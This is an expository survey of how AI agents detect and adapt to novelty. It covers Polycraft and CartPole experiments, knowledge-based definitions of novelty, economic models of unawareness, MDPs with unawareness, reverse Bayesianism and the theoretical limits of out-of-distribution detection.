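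He divides the work among four components. Suppose his underwater vehicle starts to veer to the right. The performance component, which plans and steers, continues to steer toward the target. The monitoring component compares the vehicle's course with the expected one and detects the anomaly. The diagnostic component generates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them, since they produce the same symptom but need different repairs. The repair component then revises the relevant knowledge, by adding currents to the steering controller or correcting the model of the propeller.

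Diagnosing a novelty helps an agent choose a repair, but an agent can sometimes recover without a diagnosis. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, in *OpenMIND*, describe a SAIL-ON agent that forms hypotheses about how it should behave, such as that it should avoid a block it has repeatedly failed to break. It can test such a hypothesis without knowing why the block won't break. In Angry Birds, if the agent can see no pigs but the game has not ended, it shoots at anything. Musliner and colleagues conclude that very general strategies can be effective without an explanation of the novelty. They add that some random behaviour would get an agent past certain obstacles without detecting them.

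### Definitions based on knowledge

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, count something as novel to an agent only if the agent can neither recall it nor derive it. They distinguish four cases:

- The agent has experienced the thing and remembers it, so it is not novel.
- The agent has derived it without experiencing it, so it will not be novel when it appears.
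- The agent could derive it in principle but not in practice, because that would take too long, so in practice it is novel.
- The agent's reasoning could never derive it, so it is novel.

This definition depends on what the agent remembers, whereas the experience tensor of Boult and colleagues includes every state the agent has been through. If an agent meets a fence every day but never remembers it, the fence stays novel under this definition.

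The formal version describes the agent's knowledge as a knowledge base, KB, a set of facts and rules in logic. Let σ be the agent's description of what it now observes. The symbol ⊢ means "is enough to derive", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The agent detects a novelty if

KB ∪ σ ⊢ ⊥

When an agent's knowledge KB contradicts its observations σ, the agent looks for the smallest set of beliefs Φ that it could give up to make (KB − Φ) ∪ σ consistent. Such a contradiction is one sign of novelty, and an object the agent has never seen is another.

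Muhammad and colleagues tested this with a fence that appears around the crafting table just as the agent has gathered its ingredients. The agent believes that the squares beside the table contain air, but then it observes fence there. Because one of its rules allows only one kind of block per square, it gives up its belief about the air and records the fence as a new material. It assumes that it can break any material not marked as unbreakable, so it plans a route through the fence. Over 50 trials, it averaged 90.4 steps with the fence and 87.7 without. They also programmed an agent to expect the fence. The ordinary game was novel to that agent, which took 96.0 steps when no fence appeared.

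Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, define novelty by the elements that the agent's planning knowledge lacks. The agent starts with a domain Σ = ⟨E, F, S, O⟩, which contains the entities it knows, the predicates it uses to describe them, the possible states and its operators. A novelty is a second tuple,

N = ⟨E′, F′, S′, O′⟩

which contains new entities, predicates, states and operators. None of the entities, states or operators in N may already be in Σ, and the agent does not know the new predicates. The paper also assumes that the novelty causes an execution impasse, in which the agent carries out an operator and the expected effects do not follow. A Soar impasse can arise before the agent has done anything, but an execution impasse requires a failed action.

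The method is for tasks that are solvable but not plannable, which means that the agent's low-level movements can solve the task but its operators do not provide a plan for it. However, the paper's algorithm starts by calling the planner, which returns a plan that then fails. The definition and the algorithm are consistent only if "plan" in the definition means a plan that works.

Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described a related kind of task called a MacGyver problem, after the television hero who improvises tools from whatever is at hand. In a MacGyver problem, the agent cannot reach the goal by planning with its existing operators. It must first extend its domain, for example by discovering a new use for an object.

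The most general definition in this group comes from the Polycraft study that reported detection rates by novelty level. Goel and colleagues write K for everything the agent knows, including facts, rules and the weights of its neural networks. A representation ν of some aspect of the environment is novel if

K ⊬ ν

or in words, if the agent cannot derive ν from K. They then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. The examples below involve a supplier, a new character who appears in the game.

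| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | None of the agent's plans works, but one would if it knew about the novelty | Only the supplier can provide a necessary ingredient |
| Obstructive | One of the agent's actions fails | Crafting no longer works, but the supplier trades pogo sticks |
| Beneficial | Knowing about the novelty allows a shorter plan than any the agent had | The supplier gives pogo sticks away |
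| Nuisance | Knowing about the novelty allows no shorter plan | The supplier charges exactly the ingredients for crafting a pogo stick |

"Nuisance" means something different here than in Boult and colleagues' framework, where it refers to a gap between world regret and observation regret.

Read literally, the condition K ⊬ ν includes ordinary ignorance. The Polycraft agent perceives only the room it is in, so it cannot derive the exact positions of the trees next door. Those positions would all count as novel, even though they are unremarkable. Goel and colleagues accept that an agent may find many trivial novelties, and they limit its exploration mostly to cases in which the task is at risk. In practice, then, whether a novelty matters depends largely on how it affects the agent's plans.

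### From an impasse to a pogo stick

The main example in *RAPid-Learn* shows how an agent recovers after a novelty makes one of its actions fail. In the normal game, the agent breaks trees into logs, makes planks and sticks, and crafts a tree tap. It uses the tap on any tree to extract rubber, and then crafts a pogo stick. The researchers then introduce a rubber tree. The agent can obtain rubber only by placing the tap in front of this tree, which requires a new action, place-tree-tap.

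The agent follows its old plan until it tries to extract rubber. According to its description of that operator, rubber should then be in the inventory, but none appears, which is the execution impasse. The agent checks whether it has already learned another way to carry out the operator. It has not, so it starts a reinforcement learner to find one.

The learner does not have to learn the whole game. It succeeds once it has achieved what the failed operator should have achieved and the planner can find a way from there to the pogo stick. It also concentrates on whatever is new. At the start of some attempts, it walks up to a new object. On some steps, it adjusts its score for each action a by

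± c √(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(a) is how often it has tried the action, and c is a constant. The sign is plus for new actions and for the operator that failed, and minus for everything else. With c at 1, a new action that the agent has tried 4 times in 100 steps gains about 1.07, while one it has tried 50 times gains only 0.30. The learner therefore favours place-tree-tap until it has tried it often.

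The agent eventually learns to stand one block from the rubber tree, place the tap beside the tree and extract the rubber. It stores this sequence as a new way to carry out the failed operator, returns to its original plan and crafts the pogo stick.

This accommodation differs from chunking in Soar, where the new rule prevents the same impasse from recurring. In the published algorithm for RAPid-Learn, the agent always tries the old operator first and uses the learned sequence only when that operator fails. Its performance recovers, but it keeps the false belief that the tap works on any tree. The method also depends on the simulator for a list of objects and actions, which the agent compares with its own list to find what is new. A robot with a camera would first have to recognise the rubber tree as a new kind of tree.

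### Results of an integrated system

The agent in the larger Polycraft study combines these methods. Goel and colleagues gave it a planner and a component that compares the predicted state of the game with the observed one. When an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects its description of the action and plans again. When an action has no effect, the agent can try it again, look for a missing precondition, or experiment with related actions. One version adds the reinforcement learner from *RAPid-Learn* as a last resort, and another adds a neural network that predicts how other characters behave.

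Each of the study's 288 novelties appeared in three tournaments of 50 games, for a total of 864 tournaments. The first 5 to 20 games of each tournament were normal, and the rest contained the novelty. The agent began with enough knowledge to predict the outcome of every interaction in the normal game. The table shows the percentage of tournaments with a correct detection, the percentage with a false alarm before the novelty appeared, and the percentage of games with the novelty in which the agent crafted a pogo stick.

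| Version | Correct detection | False alarm | Pogo stick crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 83.3 | 3.2 | 64.4 |
| With model of other characters | 86.1 | 6.1 | 64.0 |
| With reinforcement learner | 84.7 | 2.3 | 66.6 |
| With both | 88.7 | 1.6 | 61.9 |
| Detection by vision alone | 56.6 | 34.1 | Not tested |

The developers knew about most of the novelties while building the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would handle a fresh set.

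The version with both additions was the best at detecting novelty but the worst at crafting pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the two additions. When the learner explores, it changes the environment, and other characters may react. The model of those characters can then wrongly flag their reactions as another novelty, which leads to more exploration and less crafting.

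Detection rates also did not match success rates across categories. The basic agent detected 96 per cent of relation novelties, such as traders who appear in different places, but crafted a pogo stick in only 48 per cent of the games that contained them. It detected action novelties least often, yet succeeded in 94 per cent of those games. An agent can know that its knowledge has failed without being able to repair it, and its plan can still work when it is wrong about a rival's habits.

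In a separate grid world, Goel and colleagues designed four novelties that only the reinforcement learner could solve. The agent succeeded in 0 to 5 per cent of games without the learner, while its success rates with it were 10, 21, 21 and 59 per cent, averaged over ten runs. This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in most games for three of the four novelties.

One of the study's examples helps to explain the failures. In this novelty, collecting rubber from the tap no longer works, and the agent has to break the tap instead. The agent would have discovered this by experimenting with related actions, but to save time the developers had restricted such experiments to actions that involve one object, and collecting rubber involves two, the tap and the tree. The agent usually gives up. It succeeds only when the rival happens to cut down the tapped tree first. The agent then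 breaks the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly receives rubber, and adds this effect to its description of breaking a tap.

In another novelty, the game includes birches that yield no rubber. The version with the reinforcement learner solved this by cutting down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from. Goel and colleagues warn, however, that when actions are irreversible and the environment does not reset, the learner may eliminate every possible solution.

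### False beliefs, missed opportunities and bugs

An impasse is an unreliable sign of novelty, even in Soar, which normally handles complex actions through impasses. If a household robot selects the operator "fetch" and has no rule that carries it out directly, it reaches an impasse and breaks the job into smaller steps. Laird notes that an impasse can also arise because an action takes a while to finish, and the agent then usually waits.

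False beliefs may not cause an impasse. When gravity rises in CartPole, the agent that simulates each push never gets stuck, although every simulation is wrong. In a similar case from the Polycraft study, the rival starts to mine diamonds before anything else. The basic agent does not detect the change, but it does well because its planner also happens to put diamonds first.

Beneficial novelties are even easier to miss, since the old plan still works. Muhammad and colleagues describe a new kind of tree that yields more wood. Their agent keeps using the trees it knows and never learns that it could finish sooner, much as two of the agents in *NovelGym* ignored a chest full of ingredients. Langley's problem statement excludes these cases because it covers only changes that reduce performance. An agent that investigated every new object would find more of these benefits but also waste time.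 In Polycraft, an axe reduces the effort of breaking trees, but Musliner and colleagues found that crafting one from scratch takes more effort than it can save in a single game.

A bug can also look like novelty. A planner may fail because the crafting table has disappeared, because a programmer mistyped a recipe, or because the search ran out of time. Musliner and colleagues count planner failures among the unexpected observations that lead their agent to hypothesize about novelty. They also list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" as one of their project's lessons.

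A defender of the knowledge-based view could accept that a mistyped recipe is a novelty to the agent, since the agent needs to correct its knowledge whether the recipe changed or was wrong from the start. This is reasonable if the purpose is repair, but less satisfactory if people rely on the agent's reports to learn whether the world has changed. The slow planner is a harder case because it already has all the knowledge it needs. Under Muhammad and colleagues' definition, something the agent could derive only with more time is novel in practice, so the same object could be novel to an agent on a slow computer but not to its copy on a fast one.

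Evaluators can identify some of these errors by running the agent in an unchanged environment, where any report of novelty must be a mistake. Goel and colleagues ran three such tournaments with the version that models other characters. It raised false alarms in 3 of 150 games, spread across two of the tournaments. They explain that small random effects, such as where a broken object falls, can trigger the neural network. Once an agent is in use, it may be impossible to guarantee that its environment has stayed the same.

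Expectation monitoring answers part of the criticism. The agent predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens, even if the plan is succeeding. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) applies this to CartPole. The agent infers a novelty from the divergence between predicted and observed results, then searches for a change to its model that fits the observations better. Such an agent can respond to a change in gravity even if it is never unsure which way to push.

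The same approach can reveal benefits. The agent built by Goel and colleagues spends a limited time interacting with any new character before it plans. If the supplier gives it a free pogo stick, the agent observes an effect it did not predict, records it and uses it in later plans. It would not have discovered this if it had explored only after its usual plan failed.

But monitoring can detect only departures from what the agent expects. An outside team tested the agent built by Muhammad and colleagues on 180 novel scenarios. The agent raised no false alarms and detected between 90 and 100 per cent of new classes of object, depending on the difficulty level, but only 64 to 68 per cent of changes to the attributes of familiar ones. Its developers had expected it to detect everything. It missed a change to the material of the walls around the arena because it had no beliefs about what the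 walls were made of.

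## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is something an agent is uncertain about but represents as a possibility, while an unknown unknown is something it does not represent as a possibility. The change to the arena walls was an unknown unknown for the agent that missed it, because nothing in its knowledge concerned what the walls were made of. If the agent had been unsure of the material, it could have checked it.

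### Remedies for each kind

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) applies the distinction to high-stakes systems such as self-driving cars and power grid controllers. A summary of one of Dietterich's projects, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes AI as having moved from "known knowns" (planning in deterministic closed worlds) to "known unknowns", which it handles with probabilistic models. Open worlds, where the agent does not model most of its environment, add "unknown unknowns".

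The article describes eight ideas for making systems robust, most of which suit one kind of unknown better than the other. Probabilistic inference and robust optimisation suit known unknowns. Robust optimisation means choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. If the current is expected to be between zero and two knots, Langley's underwater vehicle can pick a route that is safe throughout that range. The range has to be limited, because otherwise the safest choice would always be to stay in the dock. A system can also optimise a risk-sensitive objective, which gives up some average performance to make disasters less likely.

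None of this helps directly with kelp if the vehicle's model contains only currents. For unknown unknowns, Dietterich suggests these remedies:

- A bigger model covers more aspects of the world.
- A causal model is more likely to stay correct when circumstances change.
- A portfolio of different models is less likely to have the same gap in every member.
- A monitor for surprises can watch regularities that normally hold, even ones that do not matter to the task.

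Only the last of these can reveal that something is missing from all the models. A bigger model turns some, but not all, unknown unknowns into known ones. The two sets of remedies overlap, and in his 2024 talk Dietterich listed robust optimisation as a method for both known and unknown model failures. For example, a motor built to cope with the strongest expected current may also pull the vehicle through thin kelp that nobody anticipated.

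Researchers in open-set recognition use the same words for classes of object. Known classes are those a classifier has to identify. Known unknown classes appear in its training only as examples of "none of the above", and unknown unknown classes don't appear in its training at all. If photographs of leaves labelled "other" were added to the insect classifier's training data, leaves would become a known unknown. Bottle caps would remain an unknown unknown, and the classifier might not reject them even after learning to reject leaves.

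### Why updating cannot reach an unknown unknown

Let H be an agent's hypothesis set, the explanations it can consider. After observing data D, a Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis h in H the probability

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over every h′ in H. The resulting probabilities always add up to 1 within H, so nothing is left for an explanation outside it. Adding the missing explanation with a prior probability of zero would not help, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

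Suppose an agent believes that a coin comes up heads with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.6, and considers the two equally likely. In fact the probability is 0.9, and 100 tosses produce 90 heads. The data favour 0.6 over 0.5 by a factor of

(0.6/0.5)^90 × (0.4/0.5)^10 ≈ 1,400,000

The agent is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more tosses will make it more certain. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* explains that the probabilities converge on the best model in the known set even when that set does not contain the true model.

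The data still contain evidence of a mistake. If the probability of heads were 0.6, the agent should expect about 60 heads, and 90 is six standard deviations above that. Updating does not use this evidence because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. A separate test of fit could show that H is misspecified, meaning it contains no adequate description of what generates the data, but the test would not supply the missing hypothesis.

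An agent might instead reserve some probability for "something else". But to update that probability, it needs to know how likely 90 heads would be if something else were true, and it cannot calculate this for an explanation it cannot describe.

### The theorem on unawareness

Economists have studied unknown unknowns under the name "unawareness", partly because people cannot write contracts that cover events they have not thought of. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know.

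The usual model of knowledge starts with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event E is a set of states. The agent knows E if E holds in every state it considers possible. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and ¬K(E) is the set of states in which it does not.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story about a night when a dog did not bark and a cat did not howl. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson does not. The example has three possible states: in state a, a human intruder makes the dog bark; in state b, a canine intruder makes the cat howl; and in state c, there is no intruder and both animals are silent. Watson recognises a and b when they happen, but in c he does not see what the silence means and still considers all three states possible.

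In state c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know it, because he considers state a possible, and in a he would know. This looks like unawareness, which could be defined as not knowing an event, not knowing that one does not know it, and so on at every level. Under this definition, Watson is unaware of the human intruder in state c, but he is aware of the event that he is unaware of the intruder, so he can think about his own unawareness.

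To rule out such results, the paper treats unawareness as a separate operator U, where U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. It imposes three axioms on U and combines them with necessitation, a standard assumption about knowledge.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E |
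| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state |

The proof that these conditions exclude unawareness takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is Ω. By necessitation, K(Ω) equals Ω, so its complement is empty. Therefore U(E) is empty for every E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

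One might drop necessitation, because an agent that is unaware of something may not grasp the whole of Ω. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any real unawareness violates necessitation, so it cannot be used to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version of that model. But Dekel and colleagues prove a second theorem without necessitation. They assume only that an agent that is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself, and they show that an agent unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

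The problem comes from using the same set of states to describe both the possibilities the analyst considers and those the agent considers. If the homeowner has never thought of the regulations, the possibilities he has in mind should not specify anything about them. Dekel and colleagues sketch a fix that adds subjective states, in which a statement can be neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a generalised model that also covers several agents who may be unaware of different things.

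*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the 1998 paper does not establish its claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concludes that standard states may fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two.

The theorem limits how one can describe an unaware agent, but it does not show that agents cannot be unaware. A theory of novelty should therefore describe the environment separately from what the agent can represent. Langley does this by separating the environment from the agent's world model. If a framework instead gives the agent the evaluator's full list of states, with low probabilities for the strange ones, it turns every unknown unknown into a known unknown.

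### Searching for unknown actions

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know which particular thing it is unaware of, but it can still know that there is something it is unaware of. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) builds a theory of decisions on this possibility. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent knows every available action. In an MDP with unawareness, the agent starts with only some of the actions, plus a special one called explore, which may reveal another.

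The function D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain to be found and the earlier attempts found nothing. How D changes with t depends on the problem. Somebody looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each attempt, because there is less of the phone left to search. A mathematician looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure. If the agent tests possible actions at random, the probability stays the same.

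Suppose there is one state, one known action and one better action to be found. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the chance of failing on the first attempt is 3/4, and the chance of failing on the first two is 3/4 × 8/9, or 2/3. After t attempts, the chance of having found nothing is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

which is always more than 1/2. However long the agent explores, it will probably never find the better action. If the known action pays 1 and the unknown one pays 3, no method can guarantee an average of more than 2, even if the agent knows that an action worth 3 exists.

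A slower decline gives the opposite result. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is 1/(t + 1), which is 1 per cent after 99 attempts and approaches zero. The result depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. Halpern and colleagues prove that if this sum grows without limit, an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general the agent cannot. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, learning takes polynomial time, but if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

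Their algorithm, URMAX, explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is an estimate of the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, a δ of 0.05 and a constant discovery probability of 0.01, this takes 439 attempts and leaves about a 1.2 per cent chance of having missed an available action. URMAX does not require the number of states or actions in advance, because it starts with low estimates and keeps raising them.

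URMAX needs to know D, the agent's chance of discovering something new by exploring, and this is its weak point in open worlds. Halpern and colleagues give a helicopter as a favourable example. Engineers can divide its controls into a finite number of settings, so testing them at random has a constant chance of success. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the theory to continuous problems where only a few of a huge number of possible movements are useful. But the engineers already know the space in which the useful movements lie. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to estimate D without knowing what there is to discover. If its estimate were too high, URMAX would stop exploring too soon.

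Halpern and colleagues also leave out the agent that does not suspect it is missing any actions. Such an agent never explores, and they exclude it because the missing actions cannot affect its decisions. Their model covers unknown unknowns only when the agent suspects that there are undiscovered actions, which makes the existence of those actions a known unknown.

### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to give it a probability and adjust the probabilities of the others. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010 working paper; final version 2013) proposes that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same.

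Suppose that Langley's vehicle is veering to the right. It considers two causes, a cross current with a probability of 0.6 and a misaligned propeller with a probability of 0.4, so the odds are 3 to 2. It then learns that kelp can wrap around a propeller, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The old causes have to share the remaining 0.9:

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cross current | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
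| Misaligned propeller | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Kelp | Not represented | 0.1 |

The odds of current to propeller are still 3 to 2. The name refers to how ordinary Bayesian updating reverses the change. If the vehicle later rules out kelp, it divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Under the most important one, discovering a new possibility should not change which of two options the agent prefers if both would turn out equally well were that possibility true. For example, if the vehicle would rather adjust its steering than stop for repairs, and both would work equally well against kelp, learning about kelp should not change that preference.

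In their theory, a state assigns a consequence to each available action, so two actions and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine, and some probability moves from the old states to the new ones. Discovering a third action raises the number from four to eight, because each old state splits in two, and its probability is split between them. For example, a state with a probability of 0.6 might become two states with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18.

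The rule does not supply the probability of 0.1 for kelp. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply prior probabilities either. The comparison is fair as far as consistency goes, but an agent that has just encountered something unforeseen has particularly little to base a probability on.

Even with that number, assigning probabilities to the new states may require further assumptions. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) assumes that the results of different actions are statistically independent. Suppose a robot believes that its first tool always works and its second works with probability 0.6, then discovers that the first fails with probability 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism assigns 0.54 to the state in which both tools work and 0.36 to the state in which only the first works. Independence divides the remaining 0.1 in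 the same proportion, assigning 0.06 to the state in which only the second works and 0.04 to the state in which both fail. The independence assumption would be wrong if a single fall could break both tools.

Chakravarty and colleagues mention one experiment whose results are consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also mention a criticism that the theory does not make definite predictions about observable choices when an agent discovers a new consequence.

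Philosophers have questioned whether agents should always keep their old odds. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* examines whether the Bayesian principle of changing beliefs as little as possible extends to new concepts. According to a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, they argue that the principle does not hold in general and defend only a more restricted one.

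The rule can give different answers depending on what an old hypothesis meant. Suppose the vehicle's two original hypotheses were "something in the water" at 0.6 and "something wrong with the propeller" at 0.4, and a current was the only thing in the water it had thought of. If it treats kelp as part of the first hypothesis, that hypothesis keeps its 0.6, split into, say, 0.5 for the current and 0.1 for kelp. The odds of current to propeller are then 5 to 4. If it treats kelp as a third hypothesis, the odds stay at 3 to 2.

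*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to Mahtani's counterexamples by having the agent first work out how its old possibilities relate to the new ones, and only then assign probabilities. This order is right because no rule about ratios can apply until the agent has settled which ratios to preserve.

A discovery may also make an agent doubt its earlier beliefs. A preliminary note by Schipper (2025) describes an agent that has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one it trusts most. The agent revises every set by the reverse Bayesian rule, but the discovery can change which set it trusts most, and the agent then acts on different odds from before. Such a loss of confidence seems reasonable for a vehicle that has just discovered that its map of the sea omits kelp.

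In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that expect to make discoveries. Such an agent assigns a probability and a value to a consequence it cannot yet describe. It can then account for that possibility in its decisions, so it might keep some battery power in reserve, for example, but it still cannot prepare for kelp in particular.

### Novelty as the falsification of every hypothesis

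Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery, so the agent still needs a way to tell that its hypotheses are inadequate. In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer define novelty as this inadequacy. They start from the framework of Boult and colleagues and replace its separate spaces for the world, the observations and the agent with one general structure, consisting of a measure space and a record of observations. A measure space is a set of possible states with a rule for measuring its subsets. A theorist can use one or more of these spaces and add functions that link them.

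An indicator function then separates the known from the unknown. If X_t is the set of things known at time t,

1(X_t, x) = 1 if x is in X_t, and 0 if it is not

and x is novel if the value is 0. The known set can belong to the agent or to an evaluator, so the same event can be novel relative to one and not to the other.

The definition becomes more useful when the known set contains hypotheses. The observations can verify a hypothesis, falsify it or leave it undetermined, and something is novel once they have falsified every hypothesis in the set. Suppose an agent knows three strings, 0011, 0101 and 0110, and reads a string from left to right. If the first digit is 1, the string is novel, because all three known strings start with 0. If the string is 0111, the second digit rules out 0011, the third rules out 0101 and the fourth rules out 0110, so the agent needs all four digits. *Identifying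 Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* calls the number of observations needed to reach a verdict the sample complexity.

No finite number of observations of a random process can falsify a hypothesis with certainty, so the paper uses typical sets. A sequence is typical of a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis is close to the value expected for a sequence of that length. Two thresholds, p and q, determine when a hypothesis is accepted and when it is rejected, and results between them are undetermined.

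The paper's example is a fair coin with p = 0.7 and q = 0.6. The expected probability of heads on a single toss is 0.5. Observed frequencies between 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 support the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and those below 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 or above 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 count against it. If the first toss is heads, the observed frequency is 1, which is above 0.83. The method would then conclude from one toss that the coin is unfair, so it requires a warm-up period before its results are meaningful.

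For longer sequences, the paper uses relative entropy to measure how far the observed frequencies are from the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the result exceeds −log₂(q), which is 0.74 bits when q is 0.6. The paper presents this as equivalent to checking whether the sequence is typical, but the two tests differ when the hypothesis is a fair coin. Under that hypothesis, every sequence of ten tosses, including ten heads, has a probability of 1/1,024, so every sequence is typical by its probability alone, and only the comparison of frequencies can detect a biased coin.

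That comparison is lenient at these settings. A coin that comes up heads 90 per cent of the time is 0.53 bits away from a fair one. This is too far for acceptance, which has a limit of −log₂(0.7), or 0.51 bits, but too close for rejection. Once the frequency of heads has settled, more tosses do not resolve the verdict. With q at 0.95, the limit for rejection would be 0.07 bits, and any coin with more than about 66 per cent heads would exceed it. The choice of q therefore determines how different something must be to count as unknown.

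The paper proves that, if the true process is outside a finite set of hypotheses, the average number of observations needed to falsify them all is finite. The process must be stationary and ergodic, meaning its statistics do not change over time and one long run is enough to reveal them. As the biased coin shows, the process must also differ from the hypotheses by more than the threshold. The calculation is for an evaluator who knows the true process, while the agent has to rely on estimates. The paper leaves for future work how an agent could learn a new hypothesis after rejecting all the old ones.

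### Limits on detection

An agent can detect some unknown unknowns by rejecting every known hypothesis, but no method is guaranteed to detect them all. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can be guaranteed to perform better than chance without assumptions about which novelties are relevant.

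In a simple version of the argument, the insect classifier's detector flags some pictures as unknown, including 5 per cent of the pictures of known insects. There could be a new species whose pictures the detector never flags, whereas a device that flagged 5 per cent of pictures at random would catch 5 per cent of them. A different detector might catch this species, but one could construct another species that it would miss entirely.

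The proof does not show that such species are common. A detector can work well in practice if real novelties usually differ from known things in ways its designers expected. Its success is then evidence about those novelties and does not guarantee that it will detect others. Zhang and colleagues also criticise the use of typical sets for detection as arbitrary, which is relevant to the method of Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer.

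Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a system that trains only on known classes can approach the best possible performance as its training data grow. They prove that it cannot if known and unknown classes overlap, so that the same input could come from either. For example, if some photographs of a known stonefly look exactly like photographs of an unknown species, the best answer depends on how common the unknown species is, which the system cannot learn from its training data.

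They also prove that, even when known and unknown classes do not overlap, classifiers of limited capacity cannot always learn the task if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If the number of possible inputs is finite and the classes do not overlap, a suitable neural network can learn it. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10^2,466 possible greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades. Learnability in this sense therefore does not ensure good detection with a realistic amount of data.

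The 2025 result of Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer avoids these impossibilities by further assuming that the detector has a finite set of hypotheses and receives a long sequence from one unchanging process. The insect classifier, by contrast, has to judge each picture separately. A long sequence can provide evidence that a single observation does not, just as ninety heads in a hundred tosses can reveal a biased coin.

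Longer sequences do not remove the general limit, however. Suppose a device alternates strictly between heads and tails. Half the results are heads, so it would pass as a fair coin in a test that counts only heads and tails. Counting pairs would expose it, because two heads never come up in a row. But a device that repeats two heads followed by two tails produces all four possible pairs equally often, so it passes that test too. Counting triples would expose this second device, since three heads never come up in a row, but a longer repeating pattern could pass that test as well. Each improvement to the detector requires somebody to think of another way the world might differ from the hypotheses.

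## Is novelty in the world or relative to an agent?

Suppose one CartPole agent has trained only with gravity at 9.8, and another with every value from 5 to 20. An evaluator then sets gravity to 15 for both, which is outside the first agent's experience but well within the second's. Researchers disagree over whether both agents have met the same novelty or only the first has met one.

### The case for each side

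Molineaux and colleagues define a novelty as the difference between two environments, so in their view both agents have encountered it. Their main argument is that if novelty depended on an agent's past, nobody could fairly compare two agents on the same novelty unless the agents had identical histories.

Few agents have the same history. A hand-written planner may never have run before the test, while a reinforcement learner may have played millions of games. Under a history-based definition, the evaluator would need a separate list of novelties for each agent, and the same score might mean something quite different on each list. With a definition based on the environment, the evaluator can give both agents the same test.

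Liu and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that "novelty is an agent-specific concept", because an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another that knows more of the world. Designers have to worry about this kind of novelty. Before sending Langley's underwater vehicle to a new coast, its engineers need to know whether that vehicle can cope with kelp, even if kelp has grown there for thousands of years. Molineaux and colleagues concede that agent-based frameworks are useful for finding out how prepared an agent is.

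The argument about comparison is weaker than it seems. Under the definitions of Boult and colleagues, which use distance from experience, a gravity of 40 could be novel to both CartPole agents despite their different histories, as long as neither has experienced a gravity close to 40.

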